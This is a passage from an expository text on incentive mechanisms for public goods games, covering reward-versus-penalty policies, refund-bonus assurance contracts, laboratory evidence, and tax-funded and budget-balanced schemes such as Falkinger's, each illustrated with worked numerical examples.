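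They prove that the sponsor should never split the budget between rewards and penalties. The free riders' advantage changes linearly with the fraction spent on rewards, so it is always lowest when the whole budget goes to one or the other. If a unit of money has the same effect either way, the sponsor should reward while fewer than half the population contributes and punish afterwards. The switching point does not depend on the size of the budget or on the multiplier. If penalties are more effective per unit spent, the switch should come earlier.

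In the example, this policy needs little more than half the money that either incentive needs alone. The incentive is weakest when exactly half the population contributes, where it is worth about 0.47P to a contributor on average. This exceeds the gap of 5 if the budget P is above 10.67. A budget of 12 is therefore enough to take a population from almost no contributors to full contribution. With the same budget and starting point, rewards alone would raise contribution only to 58 per cent, and penalties alone would not raise it.

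Switching from rewards to penalties also saves money once everyone contributes, because a sponsor has to keep paying rewards to the whole population but has to impose penalties only when somebody free rides. Chen and colleagues simulated a single free rider appearing among contributors and added up the cost of restoring full contribution. Rewards cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as penalties, and the difference grew with population size. Getting from a single contributor to full contribution cost about as much with penalties as with rewards, and considerably less with the switch. The switching policy also did best when people on a grid interacted only with their neighbours.

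Chen and colleagues illustrate the principle with an example from Pamela Oliver. An arts fund that needs gifts from 5 per cent of the population can thank its donors by printing their names in a programme, while punishing the other 95 per cent would be wasteful. Their own example is a teacher with an unruly class, who should first reward the pupils who behave well and switch to reprimands once good behaviour is normal.

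A sponsor may also change the size of the budget over time. Wang and colleagues found the cheapest way to bring a population to a chosen level of contribution. Their measure of cost squares the spending at each moment, so large payments count more heavily. The best budget is always twice the amount that would make people indifferent at the current level of contribution. In the running example, a reward budget would rise from about 10 when almost nobody contributes to about 40 when almost everyone does, and a penalty budget would fall from 40 to 10.

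The reward and penalty budgets move the population at the same speed, but penalties cost less from almost every starting point. In groups of five with a multiplier of 3, going from 50 to 99 per cent contributors cost 68.57 with rewards and 7.79 with penalties on this measure. The two costs are equal if only 1 per cent contribute at the start, because the population then spends as much time at low levels of contribution, where penalties are expensive, as at high levels, where rewards are.

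### When players make mistakes

These comparisons measure success by the number of contributors and the sponsor's spending. Dong, Sasaki and Zhang (2019), in *The competitive advantage of institutional reward*, ask instead which incentive gives players the highest average earnings. Their main case has four players and a pot that doubles, so it is the running example with all amounts divided by ten. The budget comes from an equal, compulsory fee that every player pays before the game. Because free riders pay it too, the fee does not affect the choice of whether to contribute.

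If nobody makes mistakes, penalties have an advantage at middling budgets because they can sustain full contribution without being imposed. Dong and colleagues find that a mixture of rewards and penalties does better still. It spends as much as possible on rewards, which return the fees to the players, and reserves only enough for penalties to deter a lone free rider. With a budget of 12, the sponsor can spend about 9.33 on rewards and reserve 2.67 for penalties. A player who stops contributing when everyone else contributes saves 5, loses a reward of 2.33 and pays a penalty of 2.67, and so gains nothing.

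Dong and colleagues then assume that people choose at random with some probability, the error rate, and otherwise tend to copy the more successful choice. The table applies their equation and settings to a budget of 12, in the same monetary units as the running example. It compares a population without errors, which starts close to full contribution, with one whose error rate is 0.1.

| Use of the budget | Contributors, no errors | Average earnings, no errors | Contributors, error rate 0.1 | Average earnings, error rate 0.1 |
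|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 58% | 5.7 | 54% | 5.3 |
| Penalties only | 100% | 7.0 | 81% | 3.4 |
| Mixture | 100% | 9.3 | 55% | 4.1 |

When players make mistakes, penalties still produce far more contributors than rewards, but they produce the lowest earnings. Most groups include a free rider, so the group pays for the penalty with its fees and then loses the same amount again when the penalty is imposed. Rewards return the fees to the players, regardless of who makes the mistakes. The mixture is the most vulnerable to errors because it makes free riding barely unprofitable. If a tenth of the population starts to free ride, the number of contributors falls to about 70 per cent even without further mistakes.

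At an error rate of 0.1, Dong and colleagues found that rewards gave the highest average earnings at every budget, for all the group sizes and multipliers they tried. At an error rate of 0.01, penalties or a mixture were still better at mid-sized budgets. The choice between rewards and penalties therefore depends on how often people make mistakes and on whether the sponsor wants to maximise contributions or earnings. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*, Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025) prove that once the budget is large enough, penalties lead to more contributors than rewards do, with mixtures in between, even when people make mistakes. Their result covers only the number of contributors, not earnings.

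Rewards also tend to produce higher earnings than penalties when the sponsor spends a set amount on each person instead of sharing out a budget. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* compares the two by welfare, measured as the players' earnings minus the sponsor's spending. If rewards and penalties are equally effective, rewards do at least as well at every level of spending unless most of the money spent is lost. In a population of 20, this holds if each unit spent changes a player's earnings by at least about 0.12. But the measure counts welfare only while the population contains both contributors and free riders. It leaves out periods in which everyone contributes, when penalties cost nothing, so it understates the gains from penalties in a population that rarely makes mistakes.

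## Rewards that also depend on what the others do

When contributors share a reward budget, each one's reward shrinks as more people contribute. A sponsor can also pay only if everybody contributes, or only if somebody does not. Some of these rules get everyone to contribute at no cost to the sponsor, but that is impossible in the running example's public goods game.

### A bonus only if everybody contributes

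Suppose the sponsor pays each of the four players 6 if all of them contribute, and otherwise pays nobody. A player whose three partners contribute earns 16 by joining them and 15 by free riding, so full contribution is a Nash equilibrium. If fewer than three others contribute, the player loses 5 by contributing and cannot trigger the bonus, so universal free riding is also an equilibrium. Any bonus above 5 produces the same two equilibria.

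A player's decision to contribute now depends on how much they trust the others. With a bonus of 6, contributing is rational only if the player believes there is at least a 5/6 chance that all three others will contribute. If the others decide independently, each must be about 94 per cent likely to contribute. A bonus of 10 lowers this to 79 per cent, but the sponsor then pays 40 instead of 24.

This rule suits a sponsor who can see only the total. It costs just over 20, a quarter of what the proportional group bonus must cost to make contributing a dominant strategy.

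The all-or-nothing payment comes from the economics of teams. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups in which nobody can observe how hard any one member works, and found that free riding creates a need for an outsider to run a scheme that does not balance the budget. In the running example, suppose the four players can divide the pot however they like but can see only its size, which is 80 if everyone contributes and 60 if one player does not. To deter a player from keeping their 10, that player's share must be at least 10 lower when the pot is 60. Nobody knows who held back, so all four shares must fall by at least 10, a total of at least 40, but the pot falls by only 20.

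In general, the shares must together fall by nc while the pot falls by rc, so no division works if r is smaller than n, the same condition that makes free riding pay. In *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's article, Border (2004) proves the result for teams whose members choose how much effort to make. The result holds even for sharing rules in which pay jumps at certain levels of output.

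The group can escape the problem if it does not always pay out the whole pot. Border's solution is to pay each member more than their effort costs if the team reaches the efficient output, and nothing otherwise. In the example, each player could receive 19 from a pot of 80 and nothing from a smaller one. Someone outside the group has to keep whatever is not paid out, because the players would otherwise be tempted to share the 60. Holmstrom concludes that firms in which owners and workers are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that the solution does not generally work if the members dislike risk.

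### The least a sponsor can pay

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, show how to work out whether a sponsor who sees each player's choice could get all four to contribute for less than 20, and their method applies to any game with a finite number of choices. The sponsor cannot change the rules or forbid a choice, and can only promise payments of zero or more that depend on what everybody does. The players are assumed only to trust the sponsor to pay and to avoid dominated choices, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A choice counts as dominant here if it is never worse than any alternative and, for each alternative, sometimes better.

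Let z be the combination of choices that the sponsor wants, zᵢ player i's part in it and z₋ᵢ the part of everyone else. Uᵢ is what player i earns before any reward. Monderer and Tennenholtz's Theorem 1 gives the least the sponsor must pay to make z dominant for every player:

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

The price is the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by being the only one to deviate from z.

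The proof first shows that the sponsor cannot pay less. Rewarding player i for any choice other than zᵢ makes zᵢ less attractive, so a sponsor who wants to pay as little as possible rewards only zᵢ. When everyone else plays their part in z, player i must earn at least as much from zᵢ as from any alternative, so the reward in that case must be at least the most the player could gain by deviating. If the scheme works, the players choose z, and the sponsor owes each of them this reward.

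This sum is enough. The sponsor promises each player exactly the required amount if everyone follows z. If any of the others deviate, the sponsor promises a player who sticks to zᵢ slightly more than it takes to match that player's best alternative. Choosing zᵢ is then dominant for every player, so everyone follows z and the sponsor never has to pay the larger amounts.

In the running example, each player gains G by deviating alone from full contribution, so the price is

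nG = c(n − r) = 10 × (4 − 2) = 20

A fixed reward of 5 per contributor already costs this much, so making rewards conditional saves the sponsor nothing. The same bound holds if the sponsor only needs full contribution to be an equilibrium, since that requires each contributor to receive at least 5 when all contribute. Conditional rewards can still break ties. A fixed reward of exactly 5 leaves the players indifferent, but if the sponsor pays each contributor 5 when all four contribute and 6 when somebody does not, contributing is never worse than free riding and sometimes better.

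The theorem also implies that the price is zero exactly when z is already a Nash equilibrium, because nobody then gains by deviating alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate this with two users who each choose between a fast and a slow server. A user alone on the fast server earns 6, and a user alone on the slow server earns 4. If they share, each earns 3 on the fast server or 2 on the slow one. The sponsor promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast server is now dominant for user 1 and the slow one for user 2, so they choose different servers and the sponsor pays nothing.

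The same method works in the earlier public goods game where the multiplier rises from 1 with one contributor to 3 with four. Full contribution is already an equilibrium, but a lone contributor loses 7.50, so a fixed reward that makes contributing dominant costs the sponsor more than 30 in total. If the sponsor instead promises each contributor 8 whenever fewer than four people contribute, contributing is dominant, so all four contribute and the sponsor pays nothing.

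A sponsor who cannot make such conditional promises may do best by treating identical people differently. According to *Monitoring Team Members* (2022), when workers' efforts reinforce one another, those who trust their colleagues to work hard need little extra pay. Where trust is weak, a firm may pay some workers more so that they work even if they expect others to shirk. Eyal Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004) showed that the cheapest scheme that rules out shirking can pay identical workers unequally.

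In the example with the rising multiplier, the sponsor could promise three players just over 7.50, 4.17 and 0.83 for contributing, and the fourth player nothing. The player with the largest reward contributes whatever the others do. The player promised 4.17 can count on that contribution, so contributing pays for them too. The player promised 0.83 can then count on two contributors and the last player on three, so they also gain by contributing. The rewards total just over 12.50, less than half the cost of equal rewards.

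### When every contribution is needed

Some public goods are worth nothing until enough people have paid for them. Suppose four players can each contribute 10 to a good that is worth 15 to each of them, but only if all four contribute. Together they would pay 40 for something worth 60 to them. The table compares three rules for a player who contributes.

| Others who contribute | Free riding | Contributing, no refund | Contributing, refund if the project fails | Contributing, refund plus a bonus of 1 |
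|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Nobody can free ride here, because the good does not exist without all four contributions. But a player who contributes loses 10 if anyone else does not. Promising a refund if the project fails removes this risk, though a player who expects it to fail still has no reason to contribute. With the refund, 12 of the 16 possible combinations of choices are equilibria, and the project fails in 11 of them.

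A refund bonus, which contributors receive only if too few others contribute, breaks the tie. A player who contributes earns 1 instead of 0 if the project fails and 5 instead of 0 if it succeeds, so contributing is dominant. All four players contribute, so the sponsor pays neither refunds nor bonuses, which matches the zero price that the theorem predicts for an equilibrium.

The result changes if three contributions are enough and a fourth adds nothing. When all four players contribute, each earns 5. A player who stops contributing still gets the good and earns 15, a gain of 10. "All four contribute" is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and making it one costs the sponsor 10 per player, or 40 in total.

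The sponsor can still get three particular players to contribute without paying anything, but it has to name them. It would promise each of the three more than 10 for contributing whenever anyone departs from the plan, and the fourth more than 5 for staying out if one of the three fails to contribute. Nobody departs from the plan, so the sponsor pays nothing, but the fourth player earns 15 while the other three earn 5 each.

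If the sponsor offers every contributor the same refund and bonus whenever fewer than three contribute, contributing is no longer dominant, because a player who is sure that the three others will contribute prefers to free ride. In every pure-strategy equilibrium, exactly three players contribute, but the rules don't determine which three. If all four choose independently and with the same probability, sometimes fewer than three contribute.

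| Refund bonus | Probability that each player contributes | Probability that the good is provided | Average bonuses paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 48% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 53% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 62% | 2.61 |

Without a bonus, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Any bonus above zero removes it, because a lone contributor would collect the bonus. A larger bonus also makes success more likely, but the sponsor can then expect to pay something.

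### Dominant assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a promise to go ahead only if enough people take part, and to charge nobody otherwise. The economist Alexander Tabarrok added the bonus. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) starts with a town that needs a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A resident may refuse to help because the work would be wasted if the others do not build, or because the resident would be safe anyway if they do. A mayor can remove the fear of wasted work by starting only when enough volunteers have gathered. Starting only if every resident agrees also removes the chance to free ride. But the project can still fail if residents expect others to refuse. With 25 residents, the contract that requires everyone's agreement has more than 33 million equilibria, and the dike is built in only one of them.

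In Tabarrok's alternative, an entrepreneur offers each of N people a contract. If fewer than K people accept, the entrepreneur pays F to each person who did. If at least K accept, each of them pays S, and the entrepreneur produces a good worth V to each of the N people, at a total cost of C. If K = N and S is below V, accepting is the dominant strategy, because it earns V − S when everybody else accepts and F otherwise, while refusing earns nothing.

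The entrepreneur earns the most by setting K equal to N and S just below V, for a profit of almost VN − C. The entrepreneur therefore offers a contract exactly when the good is worth more than it costs. In the example with four necessary contributions, the price would be just under 15 and the profit just under 20. Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to push the price down to C/N, here 10, so that the buyers keep the gain.

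F can be tiny, since the entrepreneur does not expect to pay it. Tabarrok compares it to deposit insurance, which stops bank runs by promising payments that then never have to be made. When K is smaller than N, exactly K people accept in each equilibrium where nobody randomizes, as in the example with three contributions. In the question session of Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok explained that people keep signing up for the bonus until the project reaches its threshold. If the entrepreneur can exclude people who did not accept, as with a toll bridge, accepting is a dominant strategy for any K.

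Later versions let people choose how much to give. Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, makes the bonus proportional to each person's contribution and shows that people competing for bonuses push the total up to the target. Suppose the bonus is a fraction ρ of the contribution and the group has just reached its target C. A person who values the good at v and gives g earns v − g. By giving slightly less, this person would make the campaign fail and collect a bonus of almost ρg. Nobody wants to do this if g is at most v/(1 + ρ). Adding this up over the group gives

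ρC ≤ total value − C

Cason and Zubrickas (2017) state in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* that the group always provides the good in equilibrium, and never collects the bonuses, as long as the promised bonuses do not exceed the group's net gain from the good.

With a cost of 40 and a total value of 60, the largest suitable bonus is 50 per cent. At that rate the inequality becomes an equality, so everybody must give exactly two thirds of what the good is worth to them. Four people who value it at 9, 12, 18 and 21 would give 6, 8, 12 and 14. Economists call such payments, in proportion to what each person gains, Lindahl prices. The sponsor needs to know the total value to set the rate, but not how much each person values the good.

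### Tests in the laboratory

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017) reported the first experiment with these bonuses. Participants responded to them as the theory predicts, but with the kind of systematic deviations that economists expect from people who usually, but not always, choose the better option.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) ran a more realistic test in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, where groups of ten students raised money for projects on a simulated crowdfunding site. Each campaign lasted two minutes and needed 300 experimental dollars. A successful project paid each member a privately known amount between 20 and 100, so the average group received 600 in total. Everyone could see the running total and contribute as often as they liked. Failed campaigns always refunded contributions, and some added a 20 per cent bonus to the refund,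 either on all contributions or only on those made in the first minute.

| Bonus if the campaign fails | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall of failed campaigns | Average bonuses paid per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86.2 | 0 |
| 20% of all contributions | 60.5% | 29.0 | 21.4 |
| 20% of first-minute contributions | 67.0% | 49.8 | 12.8 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly. In failed campaigns without a bonus, 22 per cent of participants gave nothing, compared with about 8 per cent in failed campaigns with one. Failed campaigns without a bonus also fell much further short of the target, which fits the theory that a bonus removes the equilibria in which hardly anybody gives.

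Many campaigns still failed, though every project was worth more than it cost. When all contributions earned the bonus, people had no reason to hurry, and many campaigns were decided by a rush of contributions in the last seconds. Restricting the bonus to the first minute led people to contribute earlier and cut the bonuses paid by 40 per cent, but it did not lead to significantly more successes than the unrestricted bonus. Smaller bonuses helped less. Campaigns succeeded 50 per cent of the time with a fixed bonus of 3 for anyone who gave at least 30, and 63 per cent of the time with a bonus of 6.

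Tabarrok, Cason and Zubrickas have since tested refund bonuses on a problem developers face when they may need several owners to sell before a project can go ahead. Each owner hopes to hold out while others sell, as in the example where three contributions out of four were enough. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes the experiment, in which owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if too few others did. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised sales by 35 per cent, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

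The refund alone may matter less than the bonus. *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) tested a game in which every contribution has some return and reaching a threshold brings a further gain. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. Because of the return on every contribution, group members had a reason to give even below the threshold, and they would have lost less if the group fell short than in an all-or-nothing project.

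### Uncertain values

The strongest results for refund bonuses assume that the sponsor knows what the good is worth to people. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) presents refund bonuses as a challenge to Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1954 that no decentralised pricing system could provide public goods efficiently because people gain by understating what a good is worth to them. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok suggested that entrepreneurs might be able to provide bridges, harbours and canals without the state. But his original article treats getting people to contribute and getting them to reveal their values as separate problems, and concentrates on the first.

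The article also analyzes the case where only each person knows what the good is worth to them. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the entrepreneur does best to require about half of a large group to accept, and a person accepts if the good is worth at least one half to them. The contract then succeeds only half the time, even when the good costs nothing to produce, and the entrepreneur pays bonuses when it fails. If values cluster more closely, the entrepreneur can require more people to accept and still usually succeed.

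Private values also limit how much money the contract can raise. In Tabarrok's formula, the entrepreneur's expected profit before production costs is K times the probability that exactly K people accept, times the good's value to the least enthusiastic person who accepts. Only when exactly K people accept does every acceptance decide the outcome, so that nobody can free ride. In a large group, any exact number of acceptances is unlikely. With 100 people, the formula gives an expected profit of about 2 from a good worth 50 to the group. With 10,000 people, it gives about 20 from a good worth 5,000, so the profit grows only with the square root of the group's size. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that such contracts will rarely raise much money, because it is hard to find many people who certainly value a good above some minimum.

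Tabarrok suggests studying contracts with more than one round. If a first offer fails, the entrepreneur learns who accepted it and therefore who values the good highly. Tabarrok leaves open whether this would allow a better second offer, and how the prospect of one would change responses to the first. The laboratory evidence is more encouraging, since the bonus raised the success rate in the 2021 experiment even though participants there also had private values. But their projects were worth at least one and a half times the target, so the experiment did not test cases where the gain is small.

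More generally, a sponsor's rewards cannot always produce the right outcome if only the players know which game they are in. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which a player should choose one action in one situation and another action in the other, but the sponsor sees only the action. The reward for the first action would have to be at least 7 higher than the reward for the second in one situation and at least 1 lower in the other. No promise satisfies both conditions, however much the sponsor spends.

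### The sponsor's risk and false pledges

A sponsor may have to pay bonuses to many contributors after a campaign that earned it nothing. Cason and colleagues calculated what the 2021 campaigns, which had a target of 300, would have earned a fundraiser whose project cost 273. The average return per campaign was 15.4 without a bonus, 3.1 with a bonus on all contributions, and 16.4 with a bonus on early contributions. The difference between the first and last figures is well within the margin of error. If the project cost 250, the early bonus raised the return from 25.4 to 31.8. Bonuses can therefore pay for themselves, but only if the sponsor limits them and earns enough on each success.

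A bonus can also signal quality to backers of a crowdfunding project, who often know less about the project than the entrepreneur does. A bonus costs more to promise if the project is likely to fail, so entrepreneurs with good projects have more reason to offer one. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) tested this in the laboratory. Entrepreneurs offered bonuses more than twice as often for good projects as for bad ones, and investors backed projects with a bonus at more than three times the rate of projects without one.

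Another objection is that people who do not want the good may pledge money just to collect the bonus. *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* adds that they might try to sabotage the campaign. In the example with four necessary contributions, someone who pledges but places no value on the good gains 1 if the campaign fails and loses 10 if it succeeds. Pledging is profitable on average only if the chance of failure is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent, and the pledge makes success more likely.

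*Alex Tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems with refund* makes the same point in general terms. Someone who wants only the bonus loses money if the project succeeds, while someone who wants the good gains, so a bonus can be large enough to attract honest backers but too small to attract most bonus-seekers. The exceptions are projects that are plainly going to fail, where a person can collect the bonus at little risk and may pledge several times under different names. A larger bonus makes this more tempting. With a bonus of 4 in the same example, a false pledge makes money on average once the chance of failure exceeds 71 per cent.

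## Who pays for the rewards

Getting all four players in the running example to contribute takes at least 20 in rewards. This money can come from someone outside the group, a compulsory charge on the members, or voluntary payments by members.

### An outside sponsor

With n players, the bill for full contribution is nG = c(n − r). The players together gain nc(r − 1) from the public good. The gain covers the bill if nc(r − 1) ≥ c(n − r), which simplifies to

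r ≥ 2n/(n + 1)

With four players, the multiplier must be at least 1.6.

| Multiplier | Sponsor's bill | Players' gain from the public good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25 | 20 |
| 1.6 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 80 |

The required multiplier is 1.33 for two players, 1.82 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred. It stays below 2 for a group of any size, so a pot that doubles is always enough to pay for the rewards.

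This comparison suits a foundation that counts rewards only as an expense when deciding whether the project is worth funding. But the players also receive those rewards as income. At a multiplier of 1.5, they gain 20 from the pot and 25 from the sponsor, so they could repay the sponsor in full and still be 20 better off. If no money is lost in the transfer, full contribution creates a surplus whenever r is above 1.

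If only a fraction *a* of the money reaches the contributors, full contribution is worthwhile for the sponsor and players together only if *a* exceeds (n − r)/(r(n − 1)). In the group of four, this threshold is 1/3 if the pot doubles and 0.56 if the multiplier is 1.5. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* contains a version of the threshold for finite populations whose members copy one another. With a pot that doubles and a population of 20, it is 0.37, slightly above 1/3 because the gap is wider under copying.

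### How much to pay people who copy success

The bill of 20 applies when players compare their options exactly. If they copy success imperfectly, the sponsor has to choose how often it wants everyone to contribute. For a population of 20 with a sensitivity to money of 0.5, the formula from Duong and Han gave a reward of 6.02 to achieve full contribution 90 per cent of the time.

The smallest reward that meets such a target is not always the cheapest. Duong and Han start from a uniform population in which one person has just switched at random, and add up the payments to contributors until the population is uniform again. Raising the reward makes each payment larger, but it also lets contributing take over faster, so the sponsor makes fewer payments. Duong and Han prove that below a critical sensitivity, the increase in payment size outweighs the drop in the number of payments, so the smallest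 sufficient reward is the cheapest. Above it, the total cost rises with the reward, then falls, then rises again.

In the population of 20, the critical sensitivity is about 0.59. The table applies their formulas to sensitivities below and above this value, with a target of 90 per cent. The last column shows the reward that maximises welfare, as *Social welfare optimisation* defines it, when no money is lost.

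| Sensitivity | Smallest sufficient reward | Cheapest sufficient reward | Reward that maximises welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.02 | 6.02 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 5.91 | 7.5 | 5.89 |

At a sensitivity of 1, a sponsor who pays each contributor 7.5 instead of 5.91 spends about 7 per cent less in total by the time everyone makes the same choice. If all 20 people contribute and the sponsor keeps paying them, the higher reward costs 150 a round and the lower one 118. The higher reward therefore saves money only if the sponsor can stop paying once everyone contributes, and in this game people would then drift back to free riding.

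The welfare figures also cover only the rounds before the population becomes uniform, which is why they are so low. When no money is lost, a reward only moves money from the sponsor to a contributor, so welfare is 10 for every contribution in those rounds. Welfare is highest when contributors and free riders coexist for a long time, which happens when the reward is barely above the gap and neither choice takes over quickly. If the figures included the rounds in which everyone contributes, a higher reward would never reduce welfare.

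When a reward is worth more to its recipient than it costs the sponsor, as when an association buys insurance in bulk for its members, the gap between the cheapest reward that meets the target and the best one for welfare is less of an artefact. Each extra unit spent then adds to welfare, so the best reward can be far larger than the cheapest, and the sponsor has to choose between the members' welfare and its own budget.

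A sponsor could also try to save money by paying only while contributors are scarce. Duong and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which the sponsor pays only when there is a single contributor. They prove that in this case the total cost never falls as the reward rises, so the smallest sufficient reward is always the cheapest. In the population of 20, however, that reward is about 114, because one payment has to make up for the losses at every later stage.

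The total cost can also grow without limit. If people respond strongly to money, the lone contributor's reward attracts a second contributor and the payments stop. One of the two then goes back to free riding, and the sponsor has to pay again. If the sponsor instead pays up to ten contributors, contributing spreads below ten and free riding spreads above it, so the number of contributors can stay near ten and the payments can keep recurring for a very long time. The policy makes more sense in a game with a rising multiplier, where contributing is profitable without a reward once enough people do it.

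### Taxing the members

A government, a union or a residents' association can fund the rewards by charging its members. Suppose it collects 6 from each of the four players, whatever they do, and pays 6 to each contributor. If all four contribute, everyone gets their 6 back and ends with 10, the same as without the tax and reward. A player who free rides on the other three gets 15 from the pot, pays the tax and receives no reward, which leaves 9.

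If a tax on the players funds the rewards, they need no outside money, so the break-even condition for a sponsor no longer matters. At a multiplier of 1.5, the gap is 6.25, and an outside sponsor would spend 25 to bring the players a gain of 20. With a tax and a reward of 7, all four players contribute and each ends with 5.

If somebody free rides, one reward goes unclaimed, and what the group does with it affects the players' incentives. If the group sends the money elsewhere, the reward only has to exceed the ordinary gap of 5. If the group instead divides it equally among the members, a free rider recovers a quarter of the reward they gave up, so only three quarters of it counts as an incentive. The association could also put the unclaimed money into the common pot, where it doubles.

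| Use of unclaimed rewards | Gain from contributing | Reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| They leave the group | s − G | 5 |
| All members share them equally | s(1 − 1/n) − G | 6.67 |
| They go into the pot | (s − c)(1 − r/n) | 10 |

In the last case, contributing does not pay if the reward is less than the full cost of contributing. A free rider gives up the reward s, but the state puts s into the pot instead, which returns rs/n to the free rider. From the free rider's point of view, the state's contribution replaces part of their own.

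The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) give a more general version of this result. People divide their income between private spending and a public good, while the state taxes their incomes, subsidises their contributions and spends the rest of the revenue on the same good. People then reduce their own contributions by as much as the state adds, so the total does not change. The result depends on everyone knowing where the tax money goes. A player who overlooked the extra money in the pot would contribute at any reward above 5.

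### Falkinger's scheme

Falkinger (1996), in *Efficient private provision of public goods by rewarding deviations from average*, designed a scheme that works even if people take the state's budget into account in this way. The state compares each member's contribution with the average of the others' contributions. Members above that average receive t times the difference, and members below it pay the state t times the difference.

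If member i contributes gᵢ and the whole group contributes T, the others' average is (T − gᵢ)/(n − 1), and member i receives

t × (gᵢ − (T − gᵢ)/(n − 1))

A negative amount is a charge. The contributions gᵢ sum to T. The others' totals, T − gᵢ, sum to nT − T = (n − 1)T, and dividing each by n − 1 gives averages that also sum to T. The payments therefore sum to t(T − T) = 0 whatever the members contribute, a property called budget balance.

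To see when contributing is dominant, suppose that a member contributes one more unit. The member loses 1, gets r/n back from the pot and t from the scheme, while the others' average stays the same. The extra unit pays for itself if r/n + t > 1, or

t > 1 − r/n

The right side is the gap divided by the cost of a contribution, which is 0.5 in the example. With t = 0.6, a player's earnings are as follows.

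| Others who contribute | Payment to a contributor | Charge to a free rider | Earnings from contributing | Earnings from free riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 9 |

Contributing earns 1 more than free riding in every row, the same advantage as a sponsor's fixed reward of 6 gives. If one player free rides on three contributors, the free rider pays 6 and each contributor receives 2. If everyone contributes, nobody pays or receives anything. The scheme gives the same results as a tax that funds a reward of 8 and returns unclaimed rewards to all members in equal shares.

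The state can balance the budget here because it sees who contributed. Holmstrom showed that a team cannot both balance its budget and prevent free riding if it can see only its total output.

The scheme also saves money when contributing costs some members more than others. In the earlier example with costs of 6, 8, 10 and 12, a sponsor had to pay just over 28 in uniform rewards. If the state instead multiplies the difference in the number of contributions by just over 7, all four members contribute without outside money.

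### Setting the rate without knowing the benefits

Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004) explain in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment* that Falkinger's scheme is most useful where people would contribute something without it. In that case the state needs to know only the number of members, although the rule t > 1 − r/n seems to require it to know the multiplier r too.

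In their experiment, each of two people divides 50 points between a private account and a public one. A point in the public account earns 1 for each of them. In the private account, each further point earns less than the one before, starting at 5 and falling by 0.1 with each point. Someone who considers only their own earnings keeps 40 points, because the fortieth earns 1, and contributes 10. Since a contributed point earns 2 for the pair, they earn the most together when each contributes 20.

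The scheme refunds a share t of each extra point contributed, so each extra point costs the contributor only 1 − t points. With t = 1/3, each person contributes 15 in equilibrium, and with t = 9/19 each contributes 19. Contributions approach the efficient 20 as t approaches 1/2. In a group of n, the corresponding rate is (n − 1)/n, which leaves each member with 1/n of the cost of their contribution. If members benefit equally, each also receives 1/n of the group's benefit, so a member gains from contributing exactly when the group as a whole gains.

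According to Bracht and colleagues, the scheme loses this advantage in games with constant returns, where the state has to know what the good is worth to each member. This is true if members value the good differently, but in the running example the rate (n − 1)/n works without that knowledge. With four players the rate is 0.75, so an extra unit contributed returns r/4 + 0.75, which is more than 1 exactly when r is more than 1. At a multiplier of 1.5 all four players contribute, and at 0.8 nobody does, which is also better for the group.

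Unequal benefits make the right rate harder to set. Suppose that one contributed unit is worth 0.8 to one of two people and 0.4 to the other. Together they gain 1.2, so both should contribute, but a rate of 0.5 is too low for the second person, who needs more than 0.6. A state that sets a high rate as a precaution may instead reward wasteful contributions. In the group of four, a rate of 0.85 would make people contribute even at a multiplier of 0.8, when each contribution wastes money.

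Falkinger, Fehr and Gaechter found in *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods* that laboratory groups contributed much more under the scheme from the start.

### The power to collect

Taxes and Falkinger's scheme work only if the group can charge members who refuse to pay. Bracht and colleagues call the scheme a coercion solution because members cannot opt out or keep their old earnings by behaving as before. In the example with t = 0.6, a player who free rides on three contributors earns 15 without the scheme and 9 with it.

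Some members can lose even when everybody contributes. Suppose each contribution of 10 is worth 5 to each of three players but only 1 to the fourth. If all four contribute, the first three gain 10 each, while the fourth pays 10 and gets back only 4. The group gains 24, but the fourth player is 6 worse off than if nobody had contributed, and would not join voluntarily.

The incentive weakens if the group collects a charge only some of the time. A player's expected payments shrink in proportion, so t multiplied by the probability of collection must exceed 1 − r/n. The group has to collect more than five times out of six when t = 0.6, and more than half the time when t = 1.

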